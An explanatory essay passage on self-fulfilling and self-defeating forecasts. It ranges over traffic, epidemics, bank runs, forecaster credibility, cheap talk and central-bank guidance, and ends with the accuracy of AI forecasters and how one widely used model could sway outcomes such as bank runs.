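Traffic simulations show similar effects. *Multi-class within-day dynamic traffic equilibrium with strategic travel time information* (2024) finds that travel time forecasts are more accurate when few travellers respond to them. In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021), drivers who all follow the same outdated information crowd onto the recommended route. Giving the information to only some drivers lets the network carry more traffic before it becomes congested,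 but if too few have it, congestion starts sooner than if everyone does.

A real example comes from Los Angeles, where contractors closed ten miles of the Interstate 405 freeway for a weekend in July 2011. The mayor predicted "an absolute nightmare", and the press called it Carmageddon. *Carmageddon in Los Angeles* (Taylor and Wachs, 2014) reports that the warnings reached nearly every adult of driving age in Southern California. Traffic on the 405 on either side of the closure was less than half the average for four ordinary weekend days. Traffic also fell on almost all the likely detours, so drivers had not merely gone round the closure.

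As people learned that the roads were clear, they started driving again. A second closure a year later, with milder warnings, kept fewer people at home, and traffic on nearby streets rose. Drivers had also learned from the first weekend, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the warnings. The pattern is still consistent with a falling response, in which people drive less the heavier they hear traffic will be.

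### When everybody switches at once

The proof guarantees an accurate forecast only if the response is continuous. Suppose that drivers who believe the forecast all avoid the road if the announced risk is 50% or more, and all use it otherwise. With a baseline of 80%, the chance of a jam is 0.8(1 − λ) after a forecast of at least 50%, and 0.8(1 − λ) + λ after a lower forecast.

An unknown forecaster has one accurate forecast of the chance of a jam, 80%. As the forecaster's influence (λ) grows, the accurate forecast falls to 64% at λ = 0.2 and 50% at λ = 0.375. Above that, no forecast is accurate. At λ = 0.9, announcing 50% or more produces an 8% chance of a jam and announcing less produces a 98% chance, so even the best forecast, 50%, is wrong by 42 points.

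Randomising between 50% and slightly less would keep the famous forecaster calibrated, as it did for the rescued bank, but drivers would learn almost nothing from the forecasts.

Real drivers have different thresholds, which smooths the jump and restores the single accurate forecast. The problem is more serious when one institution both reads the forecast and makes the decision, as when a central bank rescues any bank whose published risk is high enough.

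### People who want the forecast to fail

Philosophers have debated such cases for decades, often using Roger Buck's example of an agricultural economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a low price. Growers who believe the prediction plant something else, and the glut never comes. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true before people believed them and became false afterwards because of how believers reacted. Researchers can check part of this definition against records because it compares two periods, rather than comparing what happened with what would have happened without the prediction. They still have to show that the growers' reaction, and not some other change in the market, made the later prediction false.

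Harel argues that responses often aren't continuous, even when they are foreseeable and nobody is trying to prove the forecaster wrong. Shoppers, for example, may resist a price of $40 much more than one of $39.99, and in a town with ten voters, a candidate's share of the vote can only be a multiple of 10%. Such jumps might make an accurate public prediction impossible, but Harel leaves that to be settled case by case. The voting example rules out only some exact forecasts of vote share. The gaps between possible shares are tiny in a large electorate, and a candidate's chance of winning can take any value even in a small town.

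Some reactions are harder to foresee. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth, and an engineer responds by inventing a way to stop it. Harel concludes that a correct prediction is impossible when people react creatively. That seems too strong for probability forecasts, since a forecaster can estimate the chance that somebody will invent a solution without being able to describe it.

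The worst case for a forecaster is an audience that wants the forecast to be wrong and can control the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player must show their coin first, and thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees, and imagines a government economist who sets the price of wheat by predicting supply. Growers who want a higher price could deliberately produce less than predicted, accepting a short-term loss to discredit the economist. This might explain some shortages under price controls, but Harel acknowledges that firms would hide such a strategy, which makes it hard to verify. If it does happen, the economist's authority makes the forecast more likely to fail, because growers gain nothing by discrediting someone the government ignores.

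Harel spends little time on self-fulfilling reactions because they can only make prediction easier. This is true if the forecaster only wants to be right, but this reasoning leaves out the choice among outcomes that such reactions can give the forecaster.

### The investor everybody follows

Levmore asks when a famous investor's prediction would defeat itself. If Warren Buffett buys a share at $30, his purchase and the imitators it attracts might push the price to $33, so his favourable judgement would come true, at least for a while. If the company's earnings then disappoint, the price will fall.

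Suppose Warren Buffett announces that private equity, meaning investment in companies whose shares don't trade publicly, is overvalued. Investors withdraw, and the price of a stake in private equity firms drops. With less money to invest, the firms keep only their most promising projects, so their average return rises. His warning would therefore defeat itself if it predicted poor returns, even though a prediction of falling prices would come true.

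Levmore presents this as a possibility that would be difficult to test. It requires private equity firms to be good at ranking projects, and Levmore expects that if the pattern recurs, investors will learn it and the forecasts will stop defeating themselves. Still, the example shows that one announcement can have opposite effects on two closely related quantities. Whether a famous investor has several forecasts that would come true may therefore depend on whether the forecast is about next week's price or the next decade's returns.

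Levmore also describes a teacher whose warning that a student will fail leads the student to study and pass. The teacher could avoid being wrong by saying that the student will fail without more study, but nobody can check that warning if the student does study. Epidemic forecasters face the same difficulty.

### A warning about Ebola

In September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues. According to CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014), Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting, "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior". The whole West African epidemic ended with 28,610 reported cases.

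The warning's own effect may explain only part of why it proved false. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017), in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, think such dire estimates probably prompted the strong international response, but they also give reasons to think the models would have been too high even without it. Many models assumed exponential growth, whereas local outbreaks slowed after a few rounds of transmission, partly because Ebola spread mainly within families. In the Guinean district of Guéckédou, growth was already slower than exponential by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention.

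The timing is another reason not to give the CDC report too much credit. The report is dated 26 September, and Chowell and colleagues place the epidemic's peak in week 40 of the year, around the start of October. Aid takes longer than that to arrive, so the report can hardly explain why the epidemic peaked when it did, although it may have sped up the decline.

People did change their behaviour, but not necessarily because of a forecast. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a model fitted to the June and July cases in one part of Liberia. When the model assumed no change in behaviour, half of the simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases by 1 November, a substantial overestimate. Adding a gradual rise in public awareness made the model fit well. People in Lofa could have become more careful because their neighbours were dying, whether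 or not they had heard any forecast. To measure a forecast's effect, researchers would need to compare similar districts where people had and had not heard it.

CDC's figure was strictly an estimate of the baseline. A self-consistent forecast would have included the response to its own publication, so it would have been lower and might have prompted less aid. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) explore this trade-off by simulating an epidemic in which people reduce contact when they hear a high forecast of peak infections. If people react quickly enough, an overestimate lowers the peak further than an accurate forecast does, while an underestimate raises it. If they react slowly, the forecast makes very little difference. Record and Pershing conclude that a self-defeating forecast may be desirable, and that accuracy is only one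 measure of a forecast's performance.

### Which way people push

| Subject of the forecast | Typical reaction | Effect on the event |
|---|---|---|
| Bank failure | Depositors withdraw their money | Reinforces, unless the alarm brings a rescue |
| Product adoption | People choose what they expect others to use | Reinforces if more users make the product more valuable |
| Traffic jam | Drivers change their route or stay at home | Opposes |
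| Severe epidemic | People avoid contact and governments intervene | Opposes |
| Election victory | Some voters join the likely winner, others back the underdog or don't bother to vote | Mixed |
| Rise in an asset's price | Traders buy, while producers increase supply | Mixed |

Forecasts about the same subject can either fulfill or defeat themselves. A forecast that a messaging service will be popular attracts users, but a forecast that a restaurant will be packed may keep diners away. In markets, the effect depends on who reacts and how soon. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a predicted stock market decline that comes true because it causes a sell-off. A forecast that wheat prices will fall can also make traders sell today, lowering the price, but it leads growers to plant less, which raises the price at the next harvest.

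For elections, Chan models one opposing reaction, in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. The closer the forecast is to 0% or 100%, the more it pulls the true probability towards 50%. If the favourite would have an 80% chance of winning without a forecast, the response function is

f(q) = 0.8 − 1.2(q − 0.5)²

and the only accurate forecast is about 73%. A strong enough bandwagon effect could outweigh this reaction and create several accurate forecasts, so the number has to come from measuring voters' responses to different forecasts.

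Sometimes only some of the possible forecasts provoke an opposing reaction. Suppose the central bank promises to rescue the balanced bank whenever the published risk reaches 60%. At λ = 0.8, a forecast of 89% now triggers a rescue, which makes the forecast wrong. Forecasts of 11% and 50% remain accurate because both are too low to trigger a rescue. The forecaster can still choose between those two, but can no longer make the bank's failure likely by predicting it.

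## How credibility is earned, reinforced and lost

So far, each forecaster's credibility has been a fixed number. In practice, people trust a forecaster more after a run of correct forecasts and less after a miss. A forecaster who starts with only one possible forecast that would come true can therefore later have several, even without gaining new listeners.

### Five correct forecasts

Suppose listeners can't tell whether a new forecaster is an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. They start out 10% confident that the forecaster is an expert, which is odds of 1 to 9. An expert is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely as a guesser to get a forecast right, so by Bayes' rule each hit multiplies the odds by 1.8. An expert is a fifth as likely as a guesser to be wrong, so each miss divides the odds by 5.

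In this example, the listeners' belief is the forecaster's credibility, and the forecaster reaches 90% of the depositors of the balanced bank, which has a 50% baseline and a reaction that squares the odds.

| Hits in a row | Belief that the forecaster is an expert | Influence λ | Accurate forecasts for the balanced bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 | 50% |
| 2 | 26% | 0.24 | 50% |
| 4 | 54% | 0.48 | 50% |
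| 5 | 68% | 0.61 | 27%, 50%, 73% |
| 6 | 79% | 0.71 | 17%, 50%, 83% |
| 8 | 92% | 0.83 | 9%, 50%, 91% |

The fifth hit raises the forecaster's influence above the threshold of 0.5. A miss right after it would cut the belief to 30% and influence to 0.27, and only one forecast would again be accurate. After eight hits, one miss still leaves influence at 0.64, but a second cuts it to 0.30.

Guessers can build the same record by luck. Suppose listeners start out believing that one newcomer in ten is an expert, and they are right. Of 1,000 newcomers, 100 are then experts and 900 are guessers. About 59 of the experts and 28 of the guessers will get their first five forecasts right. So roughly a third of the forecasters who become credible enough this way to have more than one forecast that would come true have no skill.

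Weighting a forecast by the listener's belief that the forecaster is an expert is a simplification. A careful listener who is 68% sure of the forecaster's expertise would give the next forecast a 77% chance of being right, because even a guesser is right half the time. More hits still move the listener further, but the exact point at which a second forecast would also come true depends on how people act on their trust.

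### When a hit stops being evidence

The factor of 1.8 is correct only if the forecasts don't affect what happens. Suppose the first five concerned foreign elections, which the forecaster couldn't influence, and the next few concern a series of balanced banks. A guesser can toss a coin to choose between the 27% and 73% forecasts, and the outcome given the higher probability will happen 73% of the time. Even an expert who was always right would be right only 1/0.73 = 1.37 times as often as the guesser. If experts are still right 90% of the time, the factor is 1.23.

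After eight hits, listeners who allow for the forecaster's influence on outcomes will be 77% sure of the forecaster's expertise, while those who don't will be 92% sure. The second group's growing trust makes the next hit more likely, even for a guesser. With these listeners, a guesser who has five hits has a 53% chance of getting the next three right, compared with 12.5% without influence. After eight hits, the guesser is right 91% of the time, so further hits are no evidence of skill.

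Counting hits also rewards exaggeration. After five hits, a guesser who announces certain failure or certain survival will be right about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for one who gives the self-consistent forecasts of 27% and 73%. A calibration check would expose the exaggeration, because about a fifth of the outcomes announced as certain wouldn't happen, but it wouldn't expose a guesser who kept to the self-consistent forecasts.

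People treat the success of self-fulfilling forecasts as a sign of quality and rely on the source more, which leads to more forecasts of the same kind. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, call this a credibility feedback loop. The sociologist Richard Henshel earlier built a theory of public predictions around what he called "prestige loops". *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (Aligica, 2009) is about their place in the history of the subject.

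### No error signal

People who act on a self-fulfilling forecast have little reason to suspect it, because the outcome matches what they expected. King and Mertens imagine two police captains whose software is meant to predict where crime will be high, but a bug has made its predictions essentially random. The first captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots, where they record more crime, so the predictions look right and the captain's confidence grows. The second captain uses the predictions only to share out the difficult shifts fairly, and keeps the number of officers in each area the same. After a month, the second captain notices that the predictions don't match the crime figures and looks for the fault.

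The two captains' predictions were equally bad, but only the second captain got evidence of the error. If programmers then retrain the software on the first captain's figures, the mistake will also affect its later predictions. The example depends partly on measurement, because patrols can raise recorded crime without any change in actual crime. Forecasts of ratings, grades and arrests all have this weakness, though a bank failure is harder to create by counting differently.

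King and Mertens point out that people often rely on a prediction for reasons unrelated to the evidence behind it, such as finding it agreeable or having no other prediction available. If the prediction fulfils itself, they become more confident in whatever made them accept it, including a prejudice. The remedy is to compare cases where people used the prediction with similar cases where they didn't, but people usually need a forecast before anyone has had time to make that comparison.

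Historical cases sometimes allow a before-and-after comparison. Merton describes white trade unionists who kept Black workers out of their unions because they considered them strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with few ways to get a job except breaking strikes, so the unionists could point to Black strikebreakers as apparent justification. Merton reports that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared in industries where unions later admitted Black workers. He gives no figures, and other things changed in those decades, but this is the right kind of comparison to make.

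Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, uses Charles Ponzi's investment scheme as a natural experiment because the investment could not produce value. After the First World War, Ponzi promised investors in Boston a return of 40% in 90 days, and soon 50% in 45 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. He never attempted the trade. He paid earlier investors with later investors' money, and each payout made his promise more believable, which brought in new investors whose money funded the next payout.

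Ponzi's record came entirely from investors' trust, and it couldn't last. He promised 50% every 45 days, so a dollar left in the scheme for a year would have had to grow to about $26. A forecaster of bank failures doesn't have to pay anyone, so nothing comparable forces the loop between credibility and bank failures to end.

### Forecasts that nobody would believe

A good record doesn't make every forecast equally credible. King and Mertens note that people usually won't use a prediction unless it is plausible enough not to arouse immediate objection. For example, depositors may trust a forecaster who predicts 60% but dismiss a prediction of 99% from the same forecaster.

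Suppose the credibility of the forecaster with eight hits falls steadily as a forecast moves away from the baseline, so that a forecast 50 points away gets half the weight of one close by. For the balanced bank, the outer accurate forecasts then move in from 9% and 91% to 25% and 75%. There are still three accurate forecasts, because forecasts near 50% keep almost all of their credibility and the response is steepest there.

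The same discount has a larger effect on the safer bank, which has a baseline of 30%. If depositors gave every forecast equal weight, this forecaster could accurately announce about 5% or 86%, with an unstable forecast between them. With the discount, the alarming forecasts are so far from what depositors expect that they get too little weight to come true, and only a reassuring forecast of about 11% remains accurate. Discounting implausible forecasts therefore protects banks whose condition people can judge for themselves, but does much less for a bank whose prospects are unclear, since almost any forecast about it is plausible.

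This protection can weaken after an alarming forecast comes true at one bank, because depositors may find the next alarming forecast easier to believe, even if they would have rejected it a year earlier.

### Following a forecaster one sees through

Listeners who understand the loop should stop treating correct forecasts as proof of skill, but they may still have good reason to follow the forecaster. Biggs defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one in which at least some of the people involved misread the cause, as when depositors think that a bank failed because it was unsound. Driving on the left in Britain also sustains itself, but it falls outside this definition because every driver knows that the only reason to do it is that everybody else does. Knowing this doesn't tempt anyone to drive on the right.

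Some effects disappear once people understand them. In the Oak School experiment of 1968, researchers chose about 20% of the pupils at random and told teachers that these children were about to make remarkable progress. Eight months later, their IQ scores had risen more than their classmates'. Biggs suspects that after the press reported this result, teachers in later studies grew wary of psychologists with lists of gifted children. A teacher who knows that the list is random has no reason to act on it, even if other teachers do.

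A depositor's position is closer to the British driver's. Eight correct forecasts may show little about the forecaster's skill, but they do show that other depositors responded, which is what a depositor needs to know when deciding whether to run. King and Mertens argue that if everybody knows a "prediction" is only a means of producing the outcome, it is no longer a prediction. That seems right about the word, but the announcement can still determine what happens, as it did in the bank-run experiment, where depositors knew the forecasts were random.

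This kind of influence depends on listeners' expectations about one another, so a forecaster can lose it even if nobody has new doubts about the forecaster's ability. This happened in the two groups of that experiment that stopped responding after some forecasts failed.

A forecaster's trusted record can also influence what other forecasters predict. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a forum post, imagines an AI predictor that works out the future by revising a story until it is plausible. If the predictor believes that another forecaster is always right, it will reject any story in which that forecaster is wrong. The remaining stories are those in which the other forecaster makes a self-consistent prediction, one that comes true when announced. The post's author concedes that not every method of revision would lead to such a story.

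### Forecasters with something to gain

Listeners also have to judge whether a forecaster is honest. Suppose an adviser knows a bank's underlying chance of failure, and depositors know only that every figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The adviser works for a rival bank and wants depositors to believe the risk is ten percentage points higher than it is. If depositors believed the adviser's figure, the adviser would add ten points. If they subtracted ten points to correct for this, the adviser would add twenty, so no exact figure is credible.

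This is *cheap talk*, meaning messages that carry no direct penalty for lying and that nobody can verify when they arrive. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that in equilibrium the informed party reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. In the standard version of their model, where overshooting and undershooting are equally bad, the rival's adviser can credibly say only "below 30%" or "above 30%". Depositors then assume the middle of the range, which is 15% or 65%. An adviser who knows that the true risk is 30% would like them to believe 40%. Both 15% and 65% are 25 points from 40%, so the adviser is indifferent between the two messages. At any other true risk, the adviser prefers the honest one.

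If the adviser wants to shift beliefs by only five points, the adviser can credibly tell depositors which of three ranges the risk falls in: 0–13%, 13–47% or 47–100%. If the adviser wants a shift of 25 points or more, depositors can't believe anything the adviser says. The adviser knows the risk exactly in every case, so the difference in credibility doesn't come from skill.

The model concerns facts that the message can't change. A forecast of a run can affect how many depositors withdraw, so the rival's adviser doesn't have to lie. If forecasts of 9% and 91% would both come true, the adviser can pick 91% and be right. Depositors who know the adviser's motive may still withdraw if they expect others to, which would improve the adviser's record.

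A forecaster can also tell the truth for years in order to deceive people later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies people whose motives are uncertain and who become credible by consistently giving accurate, valuable information. It identifies situations in which they benefit from using that credibility to deceive. When information is noisy, a forecaster may be able to do this more than once. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) shows that because even honest insiders are sometimes wrong, dishonest ones can distort prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

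In the trust-updating example, a forecaster with eight hits deliberately gives one false forecast. Listeners' confidence that the forecaster is a real expert drops from 92% to 71%, and two more hits restore it to 89%. Their confidence can recover because they expect even a real expert to be wrong one time in ten. If they expected experts never to be wrong, a single miss would end the forecaster's credibility for good.

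Even a forecaster with no stake in the outcome wants to look well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows how this can distort forecasts. Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2%, but one forecaster's own analysis points to 4%. If the two sources are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who take that forecast at face value can work out that the analysis pointed to 4%, and will later judge the forecaster by how close that figure was to actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, so would like clients to think the analysis pointed to 3%, and can achieve this by announcing 2.5%, which is halfway between 2% and 3%.

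Clients who see through this stop trusting precise figures. In one equilibrium, the forecaster reveals only whether the analysis came out above or below 2%. If both sources have a standard error of one point, clients treat "above" as a forecast of about 2.6% and "below" as one of about 1.4%. These forecasts are unbiased but vague, even though the forecaster knows more and doesn't want to mislead anyone about growth.

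Contests have the opposite effect, because when a prize goes to whoever comes closest, a forecaster gains by standing apart from a crowd that stays near 2%. With many contestants, the same analysis leads to a forecast of about 3.2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies of real forecasters that found strong exaggeration, which is closer to the contest forecasts than to the vague ones. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory study by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people whose reputations were at stake reported more truthfully both when the outcome was more uncertain and when their evaluators assumed they were truthful.

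Ottaviani and Sørensen's main model assumes that forecasts can't affect the outcome. If they can, a forecaster who wants a good reputation has a reason to use that influence. With eight hits, announcing 50% for the balanced bank leaves it equally likely to survive or fail, but announcing 9% or 91% makes the forecaster look right nine times out of ten. Such a forecaster therefore has a reason to prefer 9% or 91% to 50%, but no reason to prefer the bank's survival to its failure.

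### Central banks

Central banks reach nearly all investors, and they have spent decades trying to build credibility. Inflation can match their forecasts and targets partly because people believe them. A firm that expects prices to rise by 8% will raise its own prices by a similar amount, and its workers will ask for wages to match.

Suppose inflation was 8% last year, the central bank announces 2% for this year, and people expect a weighted average of the two, where the weight c on the announcement is the bank's credibility. If inflation equals what people expect, it will be 8 − 6c per cent. The announcement looks badly wrong if credibility is 0.2, because inflation is 6.8%, but nearly right if credibility is 0.9, because inflation is 2.6%, even though the bank has done nothing except make the announcement. At full credibility, any figure the bank announced would come true, as in Chan's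 rule.

Real central banks can also reduce inflation by raising interest rates, even when nobody believes them, but this can cause high unemployment. US inflation fell from an average of 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, after the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker raised rates sharply. Unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982. Investors were slow to trust that inflation would stay low. In 1984, when inflation was 4.3%, the yield on ten-year government bonds still averaged more than 12%. Large budget deficits may explain some of that gap, but investors who remembered the 1970s and expected high inflation to return would also have demanded high yields.

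Low inflation after a central bank adopts an inflation target is ambiguous evidence of the bank's skill, just as correct forecasts are ambiguous evidence of a forecaster's skill. It may come from good decisions, from the public's belief in the target, or from luck, such as cheap imports. Inflation was also low in the 1990s in countries without a formal target, including the United States.

Central banks also talk about their own future interest rates, a practice called *forward guidance*. Jeffrey Campbell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago called predictions of this kind Delphic, after the oracle, and commitments Odyssean, after Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast. In a Delphic statement, the bank says what it expects to do, given its view of the economy. In an Odyssean one, it promises to do something even if it would later prefer not to. People need to trust the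 bank's judgement to believe a Delphic statement, and its willingness to keep such a promise to believe an Odyssean one.

In its guidance of August 2013, the Bank of England promised not to raise its interest rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen from 7.8% to 7%, and forecast that this would take until 2016. Unemployment was below 7% by early 2014, so the forecast was wrong by about two years. The Bank still kept its promise, and its next rate change, in August 2016, was a cut.

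A credible commitment can prevent an outcome that people fear. In July 2012, when Spain's ten-year borrowing cost was above 7.5%, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then announced a programme for buying the bonds of countries in difficulty. By the end of the year, Spain's borrowing cost had fallen to just over 5%, and the bank hadn't bought a single bond under the programme. Other measures, including a European rescue of Spanish banks, probably helped. But the promise worked much like deposit insurance, because investors who expected a buyer of last resort had less reason to sell before everyone else.

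Australia's central bank made a similar promise and failed to keep it. From November 2020, the Reserve Bank of Australia aimed to hold the yield on three-year government bonds at about 0.1%, buying bonds when necessary. Through much of 2021, it also said it didn't expect to raise its interest rate before 2024. This was formally a prediction that depended on inflation staying low. But the yield target looked like a commitment to back it up, and many borrowers treated the date as a promise.

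In late October 2021, new figures showed that underlying inflation had reached 2.1%, within the bank's 2–3% target range, sooner than the bank had expected. Investors sold the bond that matured in April 2024, and the bank didn't step in to buy. Within days the bond's yield was above 0.7%, and on 2 November the bank abandoned its yield target. It began raising its interest rate from 0.1% in May 2022, and the rate had reached 4.35% by November 2023.

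Investors were reacting partly to changed facts. Inflation was rising across the world, and defending the yield would have meant buying far more bonds at prices the bank no longer thought justified. But the yield had stayed near 0.1% for so long partly because investors expected the bank to defend it, and it jumped once they saw that the bank would not. The bank's 2022 review called the exit disorderly and acknowledged some damage to its reputation. That November its governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to people who had taken out mortgages because of what the bank had said about 2024.

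## AI forecasters: skill, use and trust

Central banks spent decades earning the trust that lets their announcements move inflation. AI forecasters are new, but they already roughly match the best human forecasters on standard questions. Whether they can choose among several forecasts that would each come true if published depends on their reach and credibility, and there is much less evidence about these than about their skill.

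### About as accurate as the best people

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. AI forecasters are usually measured against the *superforecasters*, a group of unusually accurate people identified by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, generates some questions automatically from data series such as share prices. Its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often call for judgement about a one-off event. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent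 news and combines forecasts from several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. On market questions, the system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasters' scores on an index where 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and general models without special tuning a little over 61. Even the best are a long way from certainty, since a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

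Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that today's systems are answering completely different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update often. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but these are real weaknesses in the comparison, and only a contest on the same questions can fix them.

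The forecasting website Metaculus runs a contest called FutureEval, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) published the latest scores on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals, per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
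| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won the summer contest by 0.26 points per question, but if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Hatch notes that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, so this contest doesn't fully answer the company's objection either.

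The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, people finished first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. Luck matters a great deal over so few questions, and Preseen's bot had been around fortieth in July. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers these tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

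These results make rough parity on standard, mostly short-term questions hard to dispute, but they don't show how much of the bots' accuracy is their own. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so they were almost copies. In a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, an AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. If traders rely on AI forecasts, they can take a forecast based on a wrong price as independent confirmation of that price.

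### How much better could they get?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that much of the error in forecasting comes from randomness in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. Human limitations matter much more in chess. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

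The 2026 results are compatible with this argument, since AI has so far matched the best human forecasters but not clearly passed them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 70% chance that AI will far surpass them. The blog's post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film takings. Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable, for example by capping teams' spending on players. On Metaculus, professionals improve on a constant 50% forecast by about three times as much as the markets did in sport.

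Alexander's rough guess is that, when a market stands at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, the best possible AI forecaster would on average give it a probability between 54% and 62%. Gains of this size would be valuable, but the public would be slow to notice them. A well-calibrated forecaster could average 54% on events that happen by giving some questions 64% and others 36%. This forecaster would need about 180 independent questions for its lead over the market to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. A forecaster that averages 62% would need about 50.

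Even a large gain in accuracy might therefore do little for an AI forecaster's credibility in the short run. But a forecaster can influence people without superhuman accuracy. Depositors in the bank-run experiment followed forecasts they knew were random.

### Cheap to ask

AI has changed the cost of a forecast far more than its quality. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander used FutureSearch's AI system to estimate the chance that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters for the same question would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

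General assistants are catching up with these specialised systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts them about six months behind. More than a billion people use AI, so an AI forecaster as good as the best human ones will soon be available to more people than any human forecaster has reached.

A widely used assistant can still have little reach as a forecaster, however, because very few users are known to ask for forecasts. Suppose that 60% of a bank's depositors use the same assistant and 1% of those users ask it whether the bank is safe. Its forecast then reaches 0.6% of depositors. To influence whether the bank fails, the assistant would have to give its view to people who hadn't asked for a forecast, perhaps while advising them on where to keep their savings, or someone would have to publish its answer.

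AI forecasts are now being published, so readers can learn what an AI forecaster predicts without using one. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts from three companies' systems, with their reasoning, beside those of the Metaculus community and the academic experts Bright Line Watch surveys.

AI forecasts can also reach people through prediction markets, without anybody having to trust an AI. One founder told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A bot that trades on this scale moves prices, so people who read those prices as forecasts are partly reading the bot's forecast, and they give it the same credibility they give the market.

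### When everyone asks the same model

A human adviser who speaks to clients one at a time can affect only a few people, but an AI model can give nearly the same answer in millions of private conversations. It can therefore influence a large group of people without a public announcement.

Suppose a bank fails if 40% of its depositors withdraw, and 10% will withdraw whatever happens. Each of the other depositors consults an adviser, believes the answer and acts on it, and each adviser has a 20% chance of predicting failure. The bank's chance of failing then depends on how many separate advisers there are.

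| Whom the depositors ask | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|
| Each has a separate, independent adviser | Almost 0% |
| Ten independent models, with equal shares of the depositors | 12% |
| Two independent models, with half of the depositors each | 36% |
| One model | 20% |

With separate advisers, about 28% of depositors withdraw every time, and the bank survives, so everyone who predicted failure is wrong. With one model, the bank fails if the model predicts failure and survives if it doesn't, so the model is always right. The advisers predict failure equally often in both cases, but only the single model has two forecasts that would come true.

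Two models are more dangerous than one here because an alarm from either is enough to bring withdrawals to 55%. Ten models give some protection because at least four have to raise the alarm at once. That protection depends on the models being independent, because ten models that always gave the same answer would have the same effect as one.

Forecasting models appear to be far from independent. In a test on matches at the 2026 World Cup, four AI agents picked the same winner 92% of the time. They agreed partly because many matches have an obvious favourite, but shared foundations probably contributed too. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament, the ten highest-ranked respondents all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Competing companies can therefore sell forecasts that rely largely on the same model.

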